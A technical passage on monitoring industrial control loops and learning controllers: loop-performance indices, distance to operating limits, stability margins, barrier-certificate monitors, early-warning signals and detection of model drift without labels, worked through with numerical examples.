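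A frozen copy of the original model is probably more useful. It can run beside the adaptive one for monitoring only, so its poorer accuracy would not affect control. At week 25, a model of the cooler that had kept learning would predict a valve opening of 67%, matching the actual opening and hiding the fault, while the frozen copy would still predict 50%. Engineers would have to replace the frozen copy after a legitimate change, such as installing a larger cooler, and check first that the new copy did not include the effects of fouling.

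## What does auditing control loops reveal?

A controller can be judged against a frozen copy of itself or against the best result that any controller could achieve on the same plant. Engineers in refineries, chemical plants and paper mills use the second reference in control performance assessment, or loop auditing, in which software searches the records of many control loops for the ones that work badly. The audits can find sticking valves and loops that operators have switched off. They are much worse at showing whether a loop has moved closer to an operating limit, because the best-known index measures variation around the target regardless of where the target is.

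Nearly all these loops use PID controllers, which respond to the error, its sum over time and its rate of change. A plant may have thousands of them. *Control System Performance Monitoring* (Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, 2002) reports that auditing one loop by hand takes about two hours and that the average process engineer is responsible for 400 loops, so one round would take 20 working weeks. The paper also cites an estimate that loop performance has a half-life of about six months, so the first loops would need auditing again soon after the round ended.

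### The floor set by dead time

Dead time is the delay between moving a valve and seeing the first effect on the measurement. No feedback controller can correct a disturbance during that delay, so some minimum variation always remains. *Assessment of control loop performance* (Harris, 1989) showed that engineers can estimate this minimum from routine records, without a test signal or a model of the plant. Imperial College London's *Celebrating 25 years of control loop performance monitoring* dates the field from Harris's paper.

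Suppose a controller holds a vessel at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The thermometer gives one reading a minute, and the dead time is three minutes. Let y be the deviation from the target. An engineer fits a time-series model, which predicts each reading from earlier ones, and gets

y(t) = 0.9y(t−1) + e(t)

where e(t) is the new, unpredictable disturbance in each minute. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

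y(t) = e(t) + 0.9e(t−1) + 0.81e(t−2) + 0.73e(t−3) + …

The controller's response to the last three disturbances has not yet reached the thermometer, so the first three terms would be the same under any linear feedback controller. A perfect controller would remove all the later terms. Because the disturbances are independent, their variances add up. If each has variance σₑ², then

floor = (1 + 0.9² + 0.81²)σₑ² = 2.47σₑ²

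actual variance = σₑ²/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26σₑ²

The Harris index compares the two. In one of the forms given by Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, it is

η = 1 − floor/actual = 1 − 2.47/5.26 = 0.53

Zero is the best possible score, and a score near 1 is very poor. Here a perfect controller could remove 53% of the variance, which would cut the standard deviation from 0.5 °C to 0.34 °C.

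The calculation depends on the dead time. If the engineer assumed five minutes instead of three, the same records would give an index of 0.35. Reaching the floor may also require violent valve movements, so Harris and Seppala describe gentler benchmarks, including one that lets errors die away gradually after the dead time. For some loops, low variance is the wrong aim. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, say that about two thirds of level controllers are there to smooth the flow between units by letting the level in a tank rise and fall.

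### Valves, oscillation and manual control

Dumont and colleagues warn that the index is invalid if the loop oscillates, so software should check for oscillation first. Poor tuning can cause oscillation, and so can stiction, in which friction holds a valve still until the controller pushes hard enough to make it jump. Horch's test distinguishes these two causes by correlating the controller's output with the measurement at the same instant. A correlation near zero suggests a sticking valve. When Desborough and Miller tried the test on four confirmed valve problems, it identified one, was inconclusive on two and missed the fourth.

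Testing valves directly can also mislead. At a refinery in Durban, technicians tested the valves of seven problem loops, and all seven failed a standard that allows 1% of stick-slip and slack. Only three of the loops had a valve problem that mattered. An expert using only the ordinary operating records was right about all seven loops, though the sample is small and the result depends on the expert.

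Auditors also measure how long a valve stays at its limit. The fouled cooler described earlier would fail this check only from about week 50. Time in manual mode may give an earlier warning. Nash (2020) observes in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights* that operators tend to take manual control of critical or dangerous loops that are running at or near a constraint. If operators switch a loop to manual more often each month, engineers should check whether its margin has shrunk.

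Engineers can also compare a loop with its own past. *A review of control loop monitoring and diagnosis* calls the periods when a loop ran satisfactorily its "golden periods". These provide a fixed reference, whereas the Harris floor changes with the plant because the software recalculates it from each new set of records. *Comparison of Single Control Loop Performance Monitoring Methods* (Pätsi, Ohenoja and colleagues, 2023) tested several indices on 500 fault intensities in a simulated process. Kullback-Leibler divergence, used here to compare distributions of data, identified 447 of them, while the squared tracking error identified 307 and a simpler comparison of histograms identified only 194.

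The old and new records must also match in quality. Many plants compress data before storing them. In an example from Dumont and colleagues, compression raised the measured variance of the tracking error from 32.15 to 53.85, although the loop had not changed. A new archive setting could therefore make an unchanged controller appear to be failing.

### How many loops perform poorly

The largest survey here covers 26,000 PID controllers in several continuous process industries. Desborough and Miller, of the control-system supplier Honeywell, describe data collected over two years up to about 2000. Honeywell's software combined a minimum variance benchmark with a measure of oscillation and rated 16% of the loops excellent, 16% acceptable, 22% fair and 10% poor. The other 36% were "open loop", meaning they were in manual or their output was stuck at a limit for more than 30% of the record. This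 was normal for some of them, such as a loop on a bypass used only at start-up. Valve problems accounted for about a third of the fair and poor loops.

Nash reports better figures from 116 plants in 2020. Only 14% of loops spent most of their time outside their normal mode, 20% needed tuning and 5% had excessive stiction. He concludes that control has improved since a 1993 article reported more than 30% of loops in manual and 65% poorly tuned, though he calls those earlier figures anecdotal. Control may have improved, but Nash is president of Control Station, which sells loop-monitoring software, and the 116 plants are its customers. Plants that pay for monitoring probably look after their loops better than most.

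It is harder to say how many plants audit their loops. Nash's company monitors tens of thousands of loops in 25 countries, while Desborough and Miller estimated that the process industries had about three million. *The current state of control loop performance monitoring* (Bauer, Horch and colleagues, 2016) surveyed users because it was unclear which of the many published methods worked in industry, and notes that organisational problems and access to data can be obstacles. *Industrial PID control loop data repository and comparison of fault detection methods* (Bauer, Auret and colleagues, 2019) still described fault detection methods as "not always widely used in industry", partly because a method has to be robust and fully automatic.

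### A better score with a smaller margin

Companies audit loops largely to save money, and some of the saving comes from running closer to a limit. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) says that improving a loop reduces variability and allows smoother operation "close to optimum constraints". Desborough and Miller give an example from a hydrocracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products, at BP's Grangemouth refinery. A temperature oscillation had made it unsafe to run the program that maximises the feed. Engineers retuned the controllers, updated a few models and changed some of the temperature constraints. They switched the program back on, and throughput rose. Desborough and Miller show the extra throughput but not how far the reactor was from its temperature limits before and after the changes.

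Suppose the vessel at 80 °C has an operating limit of 83 °C. An audit finds the index of 0.53, and an engineer retunes the loop, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.4 °C. The operator then raises the target until the margin below the limit is again six standard deviations. Later, a change in the feed doubles the size of every disturbance.

| Stage | Standard deviation | Harris index | Target | Margin | Margin in standard deviations |
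|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 0.5 °C | 0.53 | 80.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 6 |
| After retuning | 0.4 °C | 0.27 | 80.0 °C | 3.0 °C | 7.5 |
| After raising the target | 0.4 °C | 0.27 | 80.6 °C | 2.4 °C | 6 |
| After disturbances double | 0.8 °C | 0.27 | 80.6 °C | 2.4 °C | 3 |

Retuning alone makes the vessel safer. Raising the target then reduces the margin by 0.6 °C without affecting the index, which depends only on deviations from the target. The larger disturbances don't affect the index either, because they raise the floor and the actual variance in the same proportion. At the last stage, about two readings a day would exceed the limit if the readings are normally distributed, yet the loop still scores much better than at the start. With the target left at 80 °C, only about one reading every eight days would exceed the limit.

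An auditor can catch the higher target by plotting it and the limit next to the index. Desborough and Miller say that most control systems log operators' interventions, including changes of target, so the data usually exist. Targets also change automatically. Model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the plant to plan several moves ahead, typically adjusts the targets of the PID loops below it. If a learning controller in that position raised a target by 0.01 °C a day, the PID loop could follow it almost perfectly and keep its good score. I would therefore audit the targets as well as the loops, using the targets' values from the original safe period as a fixed reference.

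### When the controller learns

The Harris index assumes that the loop is linear and that the controller stays the same throughout the record. Harris and Seppala advise splitting the data wherever the process changes. If a record of the vessel covers equal periods before and after the retuning, the pooled variance gives an index of about 0.43, which describes neither controller. Honeywell's survey used 5,000 samples per loop. Collecting that many at one a minute takes three and a half days, and a controller that updates every hour would change its rule more than 80 times in that period. Periodic retraining is easier to handle because engineers can assess each version separately if each runs for long enough.

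Nonlinearity is a more basic problem. The floor is meaningful only if feedback cannot alter the first few terms of the series, and Harris and Seppala note that this condition can fail when the process is nonlinear. They treat the results as valid only near one operating point. A neural network may behave almost linearly while the vessel stays close to its target, but a learner that slowly moves the target also moves the process away from the point where the approximation held.

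A learner that experiments can improve its score by making the temperature less steady. Its random valve movements can't be predicted from past temperatures, so they appear in the time-series model as disturbances that no controller could have avoided. If these movements add 0.04 to the variance of the retuned vessel's temperature, and each movement's effect fades within the three-minute dead time, the actual variance rises from 0.16 to 0.20 and the floor from 0.117 to 0.157. The index improves from 0.27 to 0.21, although the standard deviation has risen from 0.40 to 0.45 °C.

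Desborough and Miller say minimum variance has "virtually no relevance" to model predictive control (MPC), since companies mostly use MPC to push a plant towards its constraints. Dumont and colleagues instead describe a test of the controller's internal model, which compares the model's prediction errors under automatic control with the plant's behavior under manual control. If the model is correct, both show the same pattern of noise. On a lime kiln at a pulp mill, the test gave too little evidence to reject the model, mainly because the controller was tuned cautiously. The same comparison could check a learning controller's model, but engineers would have to pause learning during the test.

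Recent work on advanced controllers mostly uses simpler measures. *Comparing Model-based Control Strategies for a Quadruple Tank System* (2025) tested PID, linear MPC and nonlinear MPC on a physical rig of four water tanks and scored them on tracking error and actuator movement. Neither score would change if the target water level moved closer to the rim of a tank, as long as the controller followed it equally well.

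*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) instead assesses a learning MPC with the process capability index Cpk. For the vessel, Cpk would be a third of the margin measured in standard deviations, so it would halve if the disturbances doubled. Like that measure, it would miss the 0.6 °C of margin lost between the first stage and the third. In the 2025 study, the controller only gave advice, and the study compared its predicted results for 16 test batches with historical ones. All three quality variables improved, but the predictions may leave out disturbances that would affect a real batch.

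## Can distance to an operating limit be measured during operation?

The Harris index improved for a vessel that had lost part of its margin, because the index's formula does not include the operating limit. Measuring the distance to the limit directly avoids this problem and, as Rasmussen recommended, makes the boundary visible to the people who work near it. For a temperature limit, subtracting the measured temperature from the limit may be enough. But no gauge shows the point at which a control loop begins to oscillate without settling, so engineers have to estimate it from a model, a test or the pattern of small fluctuations.

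### Slack and time to the limit

The slack of a constraint is the limit minus the current reading, or the reading minus the limit if the limit is a minimum. To compare constraints in different units, an engineer can divide each slack by its value in a period judged safe and watch the smallest ratio. At week 25, the fouled cooler described earlier still has all its temperature slack, but its valve can open only 33 more percentage points instead of 50, so the smallest ratio is 0.67. The calculation needs only readings and limits. It fails if a sensor reads low, and it covers only the constraints that someone has listed.

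Average slack hides the worst hours, so the upper tail of the readings matters more. In the server room, the 99th percentile of the daily peaks starts at 25.2 °C, which leaves 1.8 °C below the 27 °C limit. To estimate the chance of crossing the limit L, an engineer has to extend the tail beyond the data. A simple method uses the readings above a high threshold u:

P(x > L) = P(x > u) × exp[−(L − u)/m]

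where m is the average amount by which those readings exceed u. With u = 25 °C, 2.3% of the peaks exceed it, by 0.19 °C on average. For a peak above 25.5 °C, this formula gives a chance of 1 in 640 and the normal distribution gives 1 in 740, and a year of records could not tell those apart. At 27 °C, the formula gives 1 in 2 million and the normal distribution 1 in a billion. It is safer to chart a percentile that lies within the data.

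If the readings follow a trend, a fitted straight line gives a date for reaching the limit:

crossing day = t̄ + (L − x̄)/b

Here t̄ is the middle day of the record, x̄ is the average reading and b is the slope. With n independent readings, the standard error of b is about σ√(12/n³). The table applies this to the room that warms by 0.01 °C a day, whose mean temperature reaches the limit on day 300. In the table, the estimates equal the true values by assumption, and the ranges include only the uncertainty in the slope.

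| Days of data | 95% range for warming per day | Projected day the mean reaches 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.011 to 0.031 °C | day 108 to never |
| 60 | 0.003 to 0.017 °C | day 186 to day 1,032 |
| 100 | 0.007 to 0.013 °C | day 237 to day 429 |
| 200 | 0.009 to 0.011 °C | day 279 to day 327 |

A CUSUM chart would detect this drift by about day 47, but the projection would still be too imprecise then for scheduling a repair. If exceeding the limit on a single day matters, projecting the mean gives a date that is too late, because the 99th percentile reaches the limit on day 184, nearly four months before the mean. A straight-line projection also overestimates the remaining time when the change accelerates, as it did in the cooler's valve position.

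A more general forecast gives the probability of crossing a limit within the next h steps. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation runs to estimate a range for the probability of each transition between a system's states. The monitor then calculates its forecast from the most dangerous values in those ranges. Suppose a warm room has a 1% to 3% chance of exceeding its temperature limit at each step and otherwise stays warm. Over ten steps the chance is between 10% and 26%, and the monitor would report 26%. This estimate is cautious as long as the true probabilities lie within the ranges, but a controller that keeps learning can move them outside.

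### Far from the temperature limit and close to instability

The vessel from the loop audit has a target of 80 °C, a limit of 83 °C and a dead time of three minutes. Suppose its temperature changes at a rate proportional to the valve correction, and the controller changes that rate by 0.4 °C a minute for each degree of error. Oscillations in such a loop die away only if the gain times the dead time is below π/2, or about 1.57, and here the product is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

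The gain margin is the factor by which the gain could rise before oscillations grow, here 1.57/1.2 = 1.31. The phase margin measures how much extra delay the loop tolerates, as an angle within one cycle of the oscillation, and here it is 21°, or just under one minute. If the dead time comes from liquid travelling through a pipe, cutting the flow by a quarter raises it from three minutes to four, and the loop becomes unstable. A learner that slowed a pump to save energy could cause this while the average temperature was still 3 °C below its limit. The oscillation would then grow until it crossed the limit or the valve reached the end of its travel.

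Engineers can measure a control loop's stability margin during operation by adding a small sine wave to the controller's output. At the wave's frequency, the amplitude of the combined signal divided by that of the added wave is the size of the sensitivity S. If the largest ratio over all frequencies is 4, a 33% rise in gain could be enough to destabilise the loop. The measurement requires tests at several frequencies and a reasonably steady plant, and the loop amplifies the test wave most when the margin is small. The result applies only to the controller that was running during the test, so a learning controller would need a new test after every substantial update.

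The disk margin is a stricter measure because it lets gain and delay change together. It equals 1 divided by the largest value of |S − ½| over all frequencies. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals for loss of control*, calculate it for a mass on a spring whose control loop becomes unstable at a gain above 4.59. They report a disk margin of zero at a gain of 3, which contradicts their own stability limit because the gain could still rise by 53% before reaching it. Their formula gives about 0.3 at that gain. The calculation also depends on an accurate linear model, and the model may no longer be accurate if the plant has changed.

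Power grids have a similar hidden limit. A line with reactance X (its opposition to alternating current) and a source voltage E can deliver at most E²/(2X) to a purely resistive load. At that maximum, the load's resistance R equals X and its voltage is 71% of E. Connecting more load beyond this point reduces the power delivered, and the voltage can collapse. An operator can estimate E and X from the way voltage and current at the load vary together, then watch R/X fall towards 1. The estimate goes wrong if E or X changes between readings.

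Voltage is a poor measure of the distance to the limit if equipment at the load end holds it constant. With the voltage held at E, the line can deliver up to E²/X, and the voltage looks normal all the way to that limit. The equipment has to supply reactive power of (E²/X)(1 − cos δ), where sin δ is the fraction of the maximum power in use. When that fraction goes from 50% to 80%, the reactive power triples. An operator can therefore learn more from the equipment's remaining reactive power reserve than from the voltage, much as the cooler's valve position was more useful than its temperature.

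### Barrier functions allow slow erosion

A barrier function combines many variables into one number, B, which is zero or positive within a safe set of states and negative in every unsafe state. B may fall while the plant is running, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary:

dB/dt ≥ −α(B)

where α increases with B and α(0) = 0. If this holds throughout the safe set, a plant that starts inside cannot leave.

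For the server room, B could be 27 − T, with α(B) = 0.1B per hour. The condition then allows the room to warm by up to 0.3 °C an hour at 24 °C but only 0.05 °C an hour at 26.5 °C. The learner's drift of 0.01 °C a day is about 0.0004 °C an hour, so, ignoring random variation, the condition allows it until the room is within 0.004 °C of its limit. A barrier function can therefore keep a plant formally safe while the controller uses up nearly all the margin. To detect the erosion, an engineer would have to chart B over time and compare it with its value in the original safe period.

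Simple formulas rarely work for plants with many interacting variables, so researchers train neural networks to act as barrier functions. Checking a network over every possible state can take hours. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks only the states the system could reach soon. At each step, the monitor calculates a region that contains every state reachable within a set time. If that region includes an unsafe state, the monitor finds the nearby boundary where B = 0 and checks the barrier condition there. A failed check triggers a backup controller.

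In a simulation, one satellite approached another, with control decisions every 0.1 seconds. A conventional verifier gave no answer within two hours for one eight-layer network. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. With a sixteen-layer network that the verifier had found unsafe, the monitor reported a violation in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

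The monitor needs a model of the satellite and bounds on the controller's actions, but no access to the controller, so its prediction of reachable states would still hold if the controller kept learning within those bounds. Wear that changed the satellite's dynamics would be a bigger problem, because the predicted region might no longer contain the true path. Henzinger and colleagues warn that a system close to the boundary may leave the safe set before the backup can act.

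### Checking a barrier without a model

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a learned barrier using only the observed states. Their barrier, B, has the opposite sign, so a higher value means more danger. B is at least 1 outside the safe set and should not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is at most the starting value of B.

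The monitor works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each step that B will rise. The gambler's wealth M changes as

M(t+1) = M(t) × [1 + λ(B(t+1) − B(t))]

where λ is the size of the bet. If the barrier is valid, the gambler cannot expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that M ever reaches 20 to at most 1 in 20. This kind of running total is an e-process. An engineer can check it after every step and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. Repeating an ordinary 5% test doesn't give that protection, since 20 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

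Cao and colleagues increase the bet, λ, when B has been rising recently and stop betting when it has been falling. λ cannot exceed 1/B, because M could then go negative. This cap makes a smooth rise hard to detect. If B rises steadily from 0.02 and the gambler always bets the maximum, M reaches 20 when B is 0.4. If B starts at 0.2, M is at most 5 by the time B reaches 1. Fluctuations can help, because the gambler may profit from the rises and avoid betting during some of the falls.

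In simulations with valid barriers, the researchers ran 1,000 trials of 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states. With the alarm threshold at 20, the adaptive monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9% of trials from any one state, compared with at most 4.8% for a simpler monitor that always bet the maximum. On two systems with invalid barriers, the adaptive monitor's alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% and 79% of the starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the simpler monitor.

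They also tested a robot arm with six kinds of fault, such as a command rotated by 90° or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping it at the alarm reduced that to 19. They used a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 27%. No fault-free run raised an alarm. With a constant threshold and a 10% false-alarm bound, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the 180 runs. Some of the missed faults drove the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up.

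An alarm shows that the barrier condition is doubtful, not that the system is near a limit. In one simulated system, 47% of trials raised an alarm, but none left the safe set. A system can also approach the limit without raising an alarm if its movements remain consistent with the barrier condition.

### What continual updates do to the evidence

Cao and colleagues keep the barrier and the control policy fixed during each episode, such as one robot task, and allow updates only between episodes. A controller that updates at every step violates this assumption. The false-alarm bound could still hold if the barrier stayed fixed and every version of the controller satisfied the barrier's condition. But an alarm would then apply to a sequence of controllers, and the version that caused most of the rise in B might already have been replaced. Losing bets on later versions could also cancel out weak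 evidence against an earlier one.

Updating the barrier causes more trouble, because if B(t+1) and B(t) come from different versions, their difference mixes movement of the plant with a change in the measure. An engineer could avoid this by computing both values with the old version before switching to the new one. The bets would be valid again, but the original limit on the chance of leaving the safe set would no longer follow, because each new barrier redefines how dangerous a state is. Keeping a separate copy of the original barrier would preserve a fixed reference, provided that it still described the plant.

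The evidence also resets to 1 at the start of every episode. Suppose each day is an episode and a slow drift multiplies the evidence by 1.05 a day. A monitor that carried the evidence forward would raise an alarm after 62 days, but with daily resets it never would. Cao and colleagues mention methods that combine evidence across episodes but do not test them.

### Recovery slows near some instabilities

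Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach an instability, an effect called critical slowing down. In the earlier model of autocorrelated readings, slower recovery means a higher φ, the fraction of each deviation that carries over to the next reading. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and a disturbance takes about 22 readings to fade by nine-tenths, up from about 3. Without a model of the plant or a test signal, a monitor can use ordinary records to estimate the variance and the autocorrelation, which equals φ in this model.

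Van Beers and colleagues tested this at Delft University of Technology by cutting pieces off the propellers of a small autonomous drone. The drone consistently lost control at about 30% blade damage and sometimes at 15%. They completed 247 flights of about a minute each with 0%, 10% or 15% damage to one propeller, some in wind from a large fan. They then removed slower trends from each rotor's speed and calculated its autocorrelation over 0.6-second windows.

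A rotor reading from a flight with 10% damage had a higher autocorrelation than one from an undamaged flight 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At 15% damage, this rose to 76%. Autocorrelation typically increased by only 0.006 at 10% damage and 0.027 at 15%, from a baseline near 0.5, so the effect is hard to detect in a single flight, especially at 10%. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because the researchers treated the four rotors on each flight as independent, although they share the same wind and controller.

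The published version, *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the method could also apply to reactors, aircraft and self-driving cars, but this has yet to be shown. The drone had hundreds of readings a second, whereas a thermal loop may have one a minute. By a rough calculation, detecting an increase of 0.027 at two standard errors would take about 4,100 readings, or nearly three days at that rate, even if the baseline were known exactly and nothing else changed.

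A later simulation supports measuring more than control error. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems* (van Beers, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a controller balanced a pole on a moving cart while the researchers increased the force that tips the pole over. Doubling the force raised the average angle error only from 0.0024 to 0.0028 radians, while the autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79. At three times the normal force, the pole fell in 98% of runs.

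The monitor can also forecast a loss of control, but only just before it happens. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four drones, with 91 losses of control. On one drone, the monitor detected all 34 losses and raised false alarms on 2 of 11 normal flights. On another, it detected 48 of 49 losses, with an average warning of 0.44 seconds. That may be enough time for a flight computer to react, but it is too short for a maintenance team to use.

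### Missed and false warnings

On a real drone with a 14.5% loss of thrust in one rotor, the autocorrelation rose above normal during figure-of-eight flights but not during hovering, so the warning depended on the operating regime. At a 21.5% loss, three of five figure-of-eight flights crashed. The Delft researchers do not expect any warning of a sudden fault, such as a collision, and note that a poor choice of window can hide a gradual one. The method also needs a baseline from a healthy system. If the system was already close to instability when the baseline was recorded, there may be little further change to see.

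The indicator can mislead even for a simple controller. Suppose the controller corrects a fraction k of the deviation at each step, so that φ = 1 − k, and the loop is stable for k between 0 and 2. If a learner lowers k from 0.5 to 0.2 to reduce valve wear, the gain margin increases from 4 to 10, but the autocorrelation also rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which looks like a warning. If the learner instead raises k to 1.8, the gain margin falls to 1.11 and the autocorrelation falls to −0.8. A monitor that checks only for autocorrelation rising towards 1 would miss this dangerous change.

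Slower disturbances can also cause a false warning. If successive disturbances develop a correlation of 0.3, as they might during a long spell of changeable weather, the autocorrelation of the readings rises from 0.5 to 0.70, even though φ is still 0.5 and the loop recovers as quickly as before.

The slowly warming server room gives no warning of this kind, because its operator chose the 27 °C limit and the room's dynamics need not change there. The room can recover from disturbances as quickly at 26.9 °C as it did at 24 °C.

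## What can be monitored when outcomes are late, rare or unrecorded?

Thermometers in a server room show the temperature at once, but other outcomes are harder to observe. If heat wears out disks over several months, the failures that today's settings cause will appear long after the controller has changed its rule. Serious overheating may not happen even once in ten years, which leaves almost nothing to count. And if the controller speeds up the fans whenever it forecasts a hot afternoon, nobody finds out whether the room would have overheated without the extra cooling. Waiting longer reveals the late outcomes but delays the alarm. It helps very little with rare outcomes, and not at all with those that the controller's own action prevents.

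### What 300 quiet days prove

If the chance of an incident is p each day and the days are independent, the chance of n quiet days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence limit for p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is roughly

p = 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 quiet days, the data are still compatible with a daily incident probability of 1%, or three to four incidents a year. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 quiet days, which is 82 years.

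The rule also assumes that p stays the same. If engineers retrain a controller every month and cannot show that the versions are equally safe, only the latest 30 days count, and the limit is about 10% a day.

A record with no limit crossings is even weaker evidence about the safety margin. Such a record is almost certain over 300 days in a room whose limit stays six standard deviations above the mean, but it still has a 67% chance of occurring in a room with half that margin. The likelihood ratio for the wider margin is therefore only 1.5 to 1. The room that warms by 0.01 °C a day has lost half its margin by day 150, but there is a 98% chance that no daily peak has crossed the limit by then. The CUSUM on the temperature would have signalled about 100 days earlier.

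### When the outcome arrives late

A delay in recording outcomes adds directly to the detection delay. If outcomes arrive 90 days late, the slowly warming room gains another 0.9 °C in the meantime.

Engineers can estimate the total number of failures sooner by extrapolating from the ones that arrive first. Suppose 40% of the disk failures caused by one month's settings normally appear within 30 days. Eight failures in that period then suggest about 20 in total, give or take seven. The estimate will be wrong if the timing changes. For example, a hotter room might make these failures happen sooner, which would lead engineers to overestimate the total.

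*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for how far operators can still rely on their evidence while they wait for outcomes. The score combines the share of decisions with known outcomes, the age of those outcomes, the model's measured reliability and the similarity of current inputs to the original ones. The age term is exp(−0.02t), with t in days, which falls to 0.55 after 30 days and 0.05 after 150. In a simulation without any drift, the score fell below the acceptable minimum of 0.5 after about a month. Solozobov chose the weights and thresholds for one fraud dataset, so the one-month figure does not generalize. But a plant could easily display the age of the last confirmed outcome next to every performance figure.

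### Why inputs alone are not enough

In machine learning, the recorded true outcome of a case is called its label. Without labels, a monitor has only the model's inputs and what it can calculate from them. A small example shows what such a monitor cannot detect.

A server-room cabinet has no thermometer, so a model estimates from the computing load whether the cabinet has overheated. The load is high on half the days. Then the cabinet's air filter clogs.

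| | Low-load days | High-load days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Cabinet overheats, clean filter | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Cabinet overheats, clogged filter | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Overheating is now five times as common, but the loads have not changed. The model's estimates haven't changed either, because it calculates them from the load. An alarm that uses only these data is as likely to sound after the filter clogs as before, because clogging does not change how likely each sequence of loads is. If it sounds falsely in 5% of months with a clean filter, it sounds in 5% of months with a clogged one. More of the same data or a better algorithm would not help. The engineer has to measure something else (such as the airflow), obtain some labels, or assume something about how harmful changes appear in the inputs.

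Solozobov's main experiment shows the same limit on about 590,000 online transactions. Solozobov trained a fraud model on the first 30 days and used monitors to track its inputs, scores and uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods. Solozobov then relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate without changing the inputs. The monitors' combined score was the same as with no drift in all five periods, while a score that used the true labels fell from 0.167 to 0.008 in the last period. When Solozobov added noise to three inputs, the monitors detected the change in all five periods.

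The zero out of five follows from the set-up, as it does for the filter. The five out of five probably overstates how well the monitors would work in practice, because a detection meant that the score differed from its value on an undisturbed copy of the same period, which an operator would not have.

### Tests on inputs and on model confidence

The methods below come from work on classifiers for images, medical records, census data and text. None of the experiments involved a controller learning on a plant.

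A test on the input distribution compares recent inputs with reference inputs. To use it as a safety alarm, an engineer has to assume that harmful changes alter the inputs and that harmless ones mostly do not. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a counterexample. They trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then blurred the images, shifted them sideways or drew zigzags across them. All of these changed the inputs, but only the sideways shift, which looks the mildest to the human eye, consistently raised the error rate beyond their tolerance of 10%.

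A narrower assumption, called label shift, is that the mix of outcomes changes while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) relies on this assumption to use a classifier's predictions in place of the missing labels. The clogged filter violates this assumption because overheating becomes more common without any increase in high-load days.

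The choice of reference matters here too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a recent method, the weighted conformal test martingale, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when the changes are extreme or when the inputs' relation to the outcome changes. That would suit a business whose customers change slowly, but, like a moving baseline, the method may also adapt to slow margin erosion and raise no alarm.

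Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 answers a 90% chance of being right, about 90 should be right. These methods assume that the model stays calibrated when conditions change. With the clogged filter it does not, since the model still gives a 10% chance of overheating on high-load days when the true figure is 50%. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tested a label-free monitor that depends on calibration. They gradually added noise to photographs until the classifier's average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor had still not raised an alarm when the test ended.

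### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the same data may agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this in a monitor called D3M. The last layer of its network holds a probability distribution instead of fixed values. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the model from this distribution, compares each version's answers with those of the average model, and records the highest rate of disagreement. Repeating this on data from the original period gives a fixed set of reference rates. In use, D3M raises an alarm if the highest rate on new data exceeds, for example, the 90th percentile of that set.

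This assumes that disagreement rises when the model performs worse and stays low otherwise. The table shows how often several methods detected a real loss of performance from 50 unlabelled examples, at a 10% false-alarm level.

| Method | Heart disease records | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
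| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

On the photographs, the model had deteriorated, but the two distribution tests did about as well as chance or worse at detecting it. Monitoring disagreement was more dependable across the three datasets. Detectron often did better than D3M, but it needs the original training data and must retrain a model for each check. D3M's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease records.

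Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a harmless change in the data. They trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then ran it on records from later half-years. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

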